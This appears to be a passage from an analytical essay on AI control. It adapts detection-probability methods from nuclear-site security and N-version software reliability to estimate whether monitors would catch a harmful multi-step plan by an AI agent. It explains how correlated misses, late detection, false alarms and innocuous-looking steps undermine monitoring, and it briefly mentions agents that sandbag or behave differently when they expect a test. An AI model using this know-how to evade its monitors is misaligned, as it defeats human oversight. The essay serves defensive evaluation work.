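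This is 2,000 times the original estimate, and it provides no reassurance for a million uses. The method is useful only if at least one step is far beyond the agent's ability. If the agent could obtain the access it needs only once in a billion tries, the limit for a million independent uses would be about 1 in 5,000, whatever the agent wanted. Such steps are becoming harder to find in cybersecurity, where GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's better-protected test network in all 12 attempts.

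The evaluator also has to be sure that the agent did not deliberately underperform and that the list of routes is complete. Otherwise the limit will be too low.

Some limits depend on the agent's surroundings rather than its effort. Brown and Cox advise governments to spend less time guessing where terrorists will strike and more time making power grids and other systems able to survive an attack. For the server agent, the equivalent is a backup that the agent cannot reach. If the company can restore everything from that backup, deleting the data on the server does no irreversible harm, however often the agent tries and whether or not it behaved well in tests. The company would still have to check that the backup works and that the agent cannot reach it, but neither check requires the agent's cooperation.

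## The chance of detecting a chain before it is complete

A backup that the agent cannot reach limits the damage from an attack. Defenders can also try to stop the attack before it is complete, and a long chain helps them because each step is another chance to notice it. AI control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold against a model that was trying to cause harm, use the same structure. The theory comes from two older fields, physical security and software reliability.

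### Several chances to notice

Suppose a plan has k steps and a defender notices step i with probability dᵢ. The plan escapes only if the defender misses every step. If the misses are independent,

P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₖ).

With four steps and a 30% chance of noticing each, this is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With ten steps it is 97%.

Now suppose the same guard watches all four steps and is asleep 70% of the time. If he sleeps through one step, he sleeps through them all, so the chance of detection is 30% however many steps the plan has. In the chain rule, the probability of missing each later step, given a miss at the first, is 1.

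Multiplying the defender's chances of missing each step overstates the protection when the misses share a cause, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows for backups in systems built from AI agents. Multiplying also understates a dangerous plan's chance of success when the agent's own steps share a cause, so both errors make the risk look lower than it is.

### The last useful detection point

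An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. Engineers who protect nuclear sites have long accounted for this in their calculations. In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) presented a method for estimating the probability that guards interrupt an intruder in time. The method was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), part of a training course, defines the critical detection point as the last detector on an intruder's route where the guards still have time to respond before the intruder finishes. Only detections up to that point count toward the probability of interruption.

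Snell (2014) gives an example in which an intruder tries to sabotage a pump and the guards need 120 seconds to respond.

| Step | Chance of detection | Seconds left for the guards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Climbs the fence | 10% | 257 |
| 2. Crosses the open ground | 10% | 250 |
| 3. Breaks through a door | 60% | 205 |
| 4. Crosses the building | 10% | 165 |
| 5. Cuts through an inner wall | 70% | 105 |
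| 6. Crosses the inner room | 0% | 50 |
| 7. Sabotages the pump | 100% | 50 |

The guards are certain to notice the sabotage, so an analyst who counted all seven steps would put the chance of detection at 100%. But only the first four steps leave enough time, and the probability of interruption is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 71%.

If the guards could respond in 100 seconds, step 5 would count too, and the figure would rise to 91%. Making the last step take 20 seconds longer would have the same effect. A higher fence that took 20 seconds longer to climb would not raise the figure if the extra time came before the fence's alarm. If the guards needed 210 seconds, only the first two steps would count, and the figure would fall to 19%.

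Using an average response time can therefore mislead. Suppose the guards take 100 seconds half the time and 210 seconds the other half. Their average response time is 155 seconds, which gives a 71% probability of interruption. The true probability is 55%, the average of 91% for the faster response and 19% for the slower one. *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment* lets the critical point move as conditions vary, and finds a wider range of interruption probabilities than a fixed point gives.

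The guards also have to stop the intruders once they interrupt them, so Snell multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then succeed. In his example, ten guards facing seven intruders have a 90% chance of success, so a 71% chance of interruption gives a 64% chance overall of stopping the intruders.

In another of his examples, a site has five detectors, which differ in how likely they are to give the guards enough time to respond and in how likely the guards are to win. The guards defeat 56% of attacks, although 94% are noticed by at least one detector. Reporting only the detection rate would greatly overstate the protection.

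All these figures are for one route. According to the International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a typical site has hundreds of routes, and an intruder can use force, deceit or stealth on each. Sandia National Laboratories rates the whole site by its weakest route, which is the cautious choice when the intruder can pick the route. As with milestones, the rating is too high if the analyst has left out a weaker route.

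Analysts without reliable numbers sometimes rate the chance of detection at each step in words, from "very low" to "very high", and give the route the highest rating among its useful steps. Snell warns that this can disagree with the formula. For example, if a route has six useful steps, each with a 35% chance of detection, this method rates the route "low", but the formula gives 92%. The highest rating is correct if the misses are perfectly correlated, so the gap also shows how much the formula's answer depends on independence.

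### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers have tested that kind of independence directly. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers hope that different people will make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and checked the answers against a separate program that they had good reason to trust.

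The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If each program failed independently at its own rate, we would expect two or more to fail on the same test about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. We would expect three or more to fail together on fewer than one test, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight failed.

Programs from different universities also failed the same tests, so bad habits that students might have learned at the same university can't explain all the coincidences. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed all 323 too.

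Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can give wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

A second program was still very useful. When one program failed, another chosen at random also failed only about 1.8% of the time. But an engineer who multiplied the failure rates, assuming the failures were independent, would have expected about 0.05%.

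The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson say that the result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming may still be worthwhile. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

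The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program. Versions written by a single model could easily share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

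Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the fraction of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If an engineer picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

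P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so when some inputs are harder than others, failures coincide more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose that half of all programs fail on each input in a certain 1%, and none fail on the other inputs. The average failure rate is 0.5%, so if failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher.

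The same reasoning applies to a defender who watches several steps of a plan, with the plan in place of the input. Suppose the defender has a 60% chance of noticing each step of half of all plans, and no chance of noticing any step of the other half. The average chance per step is 30%, as before, but the chance of noticing a four-step plan is

½ × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 49%

instead of 76%. Adding more steps could never raise it above 50%. If a plan has passed three steps unnoticed, it is probably one of the invisible ones, and the chance of noticing the fourth step is less than 4%.

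Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions written by different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can be zero or negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. For instance, a camera and a pressure sensor make a better pair than two cameras, because darkness affects only the camera.

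The methods have to differ substantially. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) conclude that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce correlated failures. A defender who adds a second detector should therefore ask which plans it would notice that the first would miss, because its average detection rate doesn't show this.

### Testing detectors one at a time

The better two detectors are, the harder it is to show by testing that they fail independently. If each misses 1 plan in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same plan 1 time in a million. Confirming a joint rate that low would take about three million tests of the pair without a joint miss, and those tests would make it unnecessary to assume independence because they measure the joint rate directly. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification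 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) show what an engineer can conclude from separate tests without assuming independence. If a plan escapes only when all four detectors miss it, N clean tests divided among the detectors give the same upper limit on the probability of escape as N clean tests of all four together, about 3/N at 95% confidence. The reasoning is the same as for the forty failed milestone tests, with a detector's miss in place of a passed milestone.

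If each detector passes 750 tests without a miss, N is 3,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the four separate limits of 3/750 would instead give about 1 in 4 billion, but the same results could also come from four detectors that all miss the same 1 plan in 1,000.

Testing the detectors separately is no better or worse here than testing them jointly. Separate testing is therefore useful when the engineer can't get all the parts together, as happened in tests of the computerised protection systems at two British nuclear power stations. It also doesn't matter how the engineer divides the tests among the detectors.

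How the tests are divided does matter if the alarm sounds only when at least two of the three detectors flag a plan. A plan escapes if any two miss it. With 1,000 clean tests of each detector, the limit on the chance of escape is 3/2,000, or 1.5 in 1,000. If the engineer gives one detector 2,800 tests and the other two 100 each, the limit is ten times as high, because the two less-tested detectors could share a blind spot.

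All these limits hold only if the test cases resemble real attempts, which is hard to arrange with an agent that doesn't act when it expects a test.

An assessor may be fairly confident of independence without being certain. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, build the assessor's degree of belief into the calculation. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 plan in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that they are no worse than independent. In the remaining 10% of cases, they might miss exactly the same plans. The cautious estimate is then

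0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 10,000.

This estimate is a hundred times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's doubt. Reducing that doubt from 10% to 5% would nearly halve the estimate. Knowing the first term exactly would barely change it.

### False alarms

More chances to notice a plan also mean more chances to suspect an innocent person. Suppose 100,000 people a year pass through four checkpoints at a site, and ten of those people are intruders. Each checkpoint independently flags 30% of intruders and 1% of everyone else. The table shows the expected results for different alarm rules.

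| Alarm sounds if | Intruders caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any checkpoint flags the person | 7.6 | 3,940 |
| At least two do | 3.5 | 59 |
| At least three do | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under the first rule, only about one alarm in 500 is real. Requiring two flags removes nearly all the false alarms but also more than half of the detections. If the flags were perfectly correlated, all three rules would catch 3 intruders and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

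Detection also requires someone to believe the alarm. Snell's more detailed calculation divides detection into sensing, in which a device reacts, and assessment, in which a person decides whether the alarm is real. If guards have grown used to false alarms and dismiss four out of five real ones, a 30% chance of sensing becomes a 6% chance of detection at each step. Over four steps, the chance of at least one detection falls from 76% to 22%, assuming the guards judge each alarm independently. It falls further if a guard who has dismissed one alarm tends to dismiss the next one from the same person.

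Assessing an alarm also takes time. In the pump example, the guards have 165 seconds from the alarm at step 4 and need 120 to respond. If they spent another minute checking whether the alarm was real, detection at step 4 would come too late to count. Careful checking reduces false alarms, but it can move the last useful detection point to an earlier step.

### Steps that look harmless on their own

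The formula also assumes that each step gives the defender something to notice. This is often untrue of insiders, whose jobs already give them knowledge, access and authority. An employee who plans a theft might borrow a key, ask when the guards change shifts, stay late and carry out a large bag, but honest employees do all of these things too.

Suppose each of the four actions occurs in 10% of an honest employee's weeks, independently of the others. An alarm for any one of them would sound in 34% of honest weeks, too often for any guard to follow up every alarm. All four would occur together in only 0.01% of honest weeks, so the combination is much more informative.

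| Alarm sounds after | False alarms in 100,000 honest weeks |
|---|---|
| The first action | 10,000 |
| The first two | 1,000 |
| The first three | 100 |
| All four | 10 |

Waiting for more of the pattern makes each alarm more reliable but leaves less time to respond. By the time all four actions have occurred, the employee has left with the bag. If the guards need an hour to respond, they may have to act after the second action and accept a hundred times as many false alarms as they would get by waiting for the fourth.

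Honest actions can also share a cause. During a stocktake, an employee might borrow keys, talk to the guards, stay late and carry out boxes, all in the same week. If 1% of honest weeks involve a stocktake like this, even an alarm that requires all four actions will sound about 1,000 times in 100,000 weeks, instead of 10. A defender could remove most of those false alarms by checking the stocktake schedule, but would then miss a thief who struck during a stocktake.
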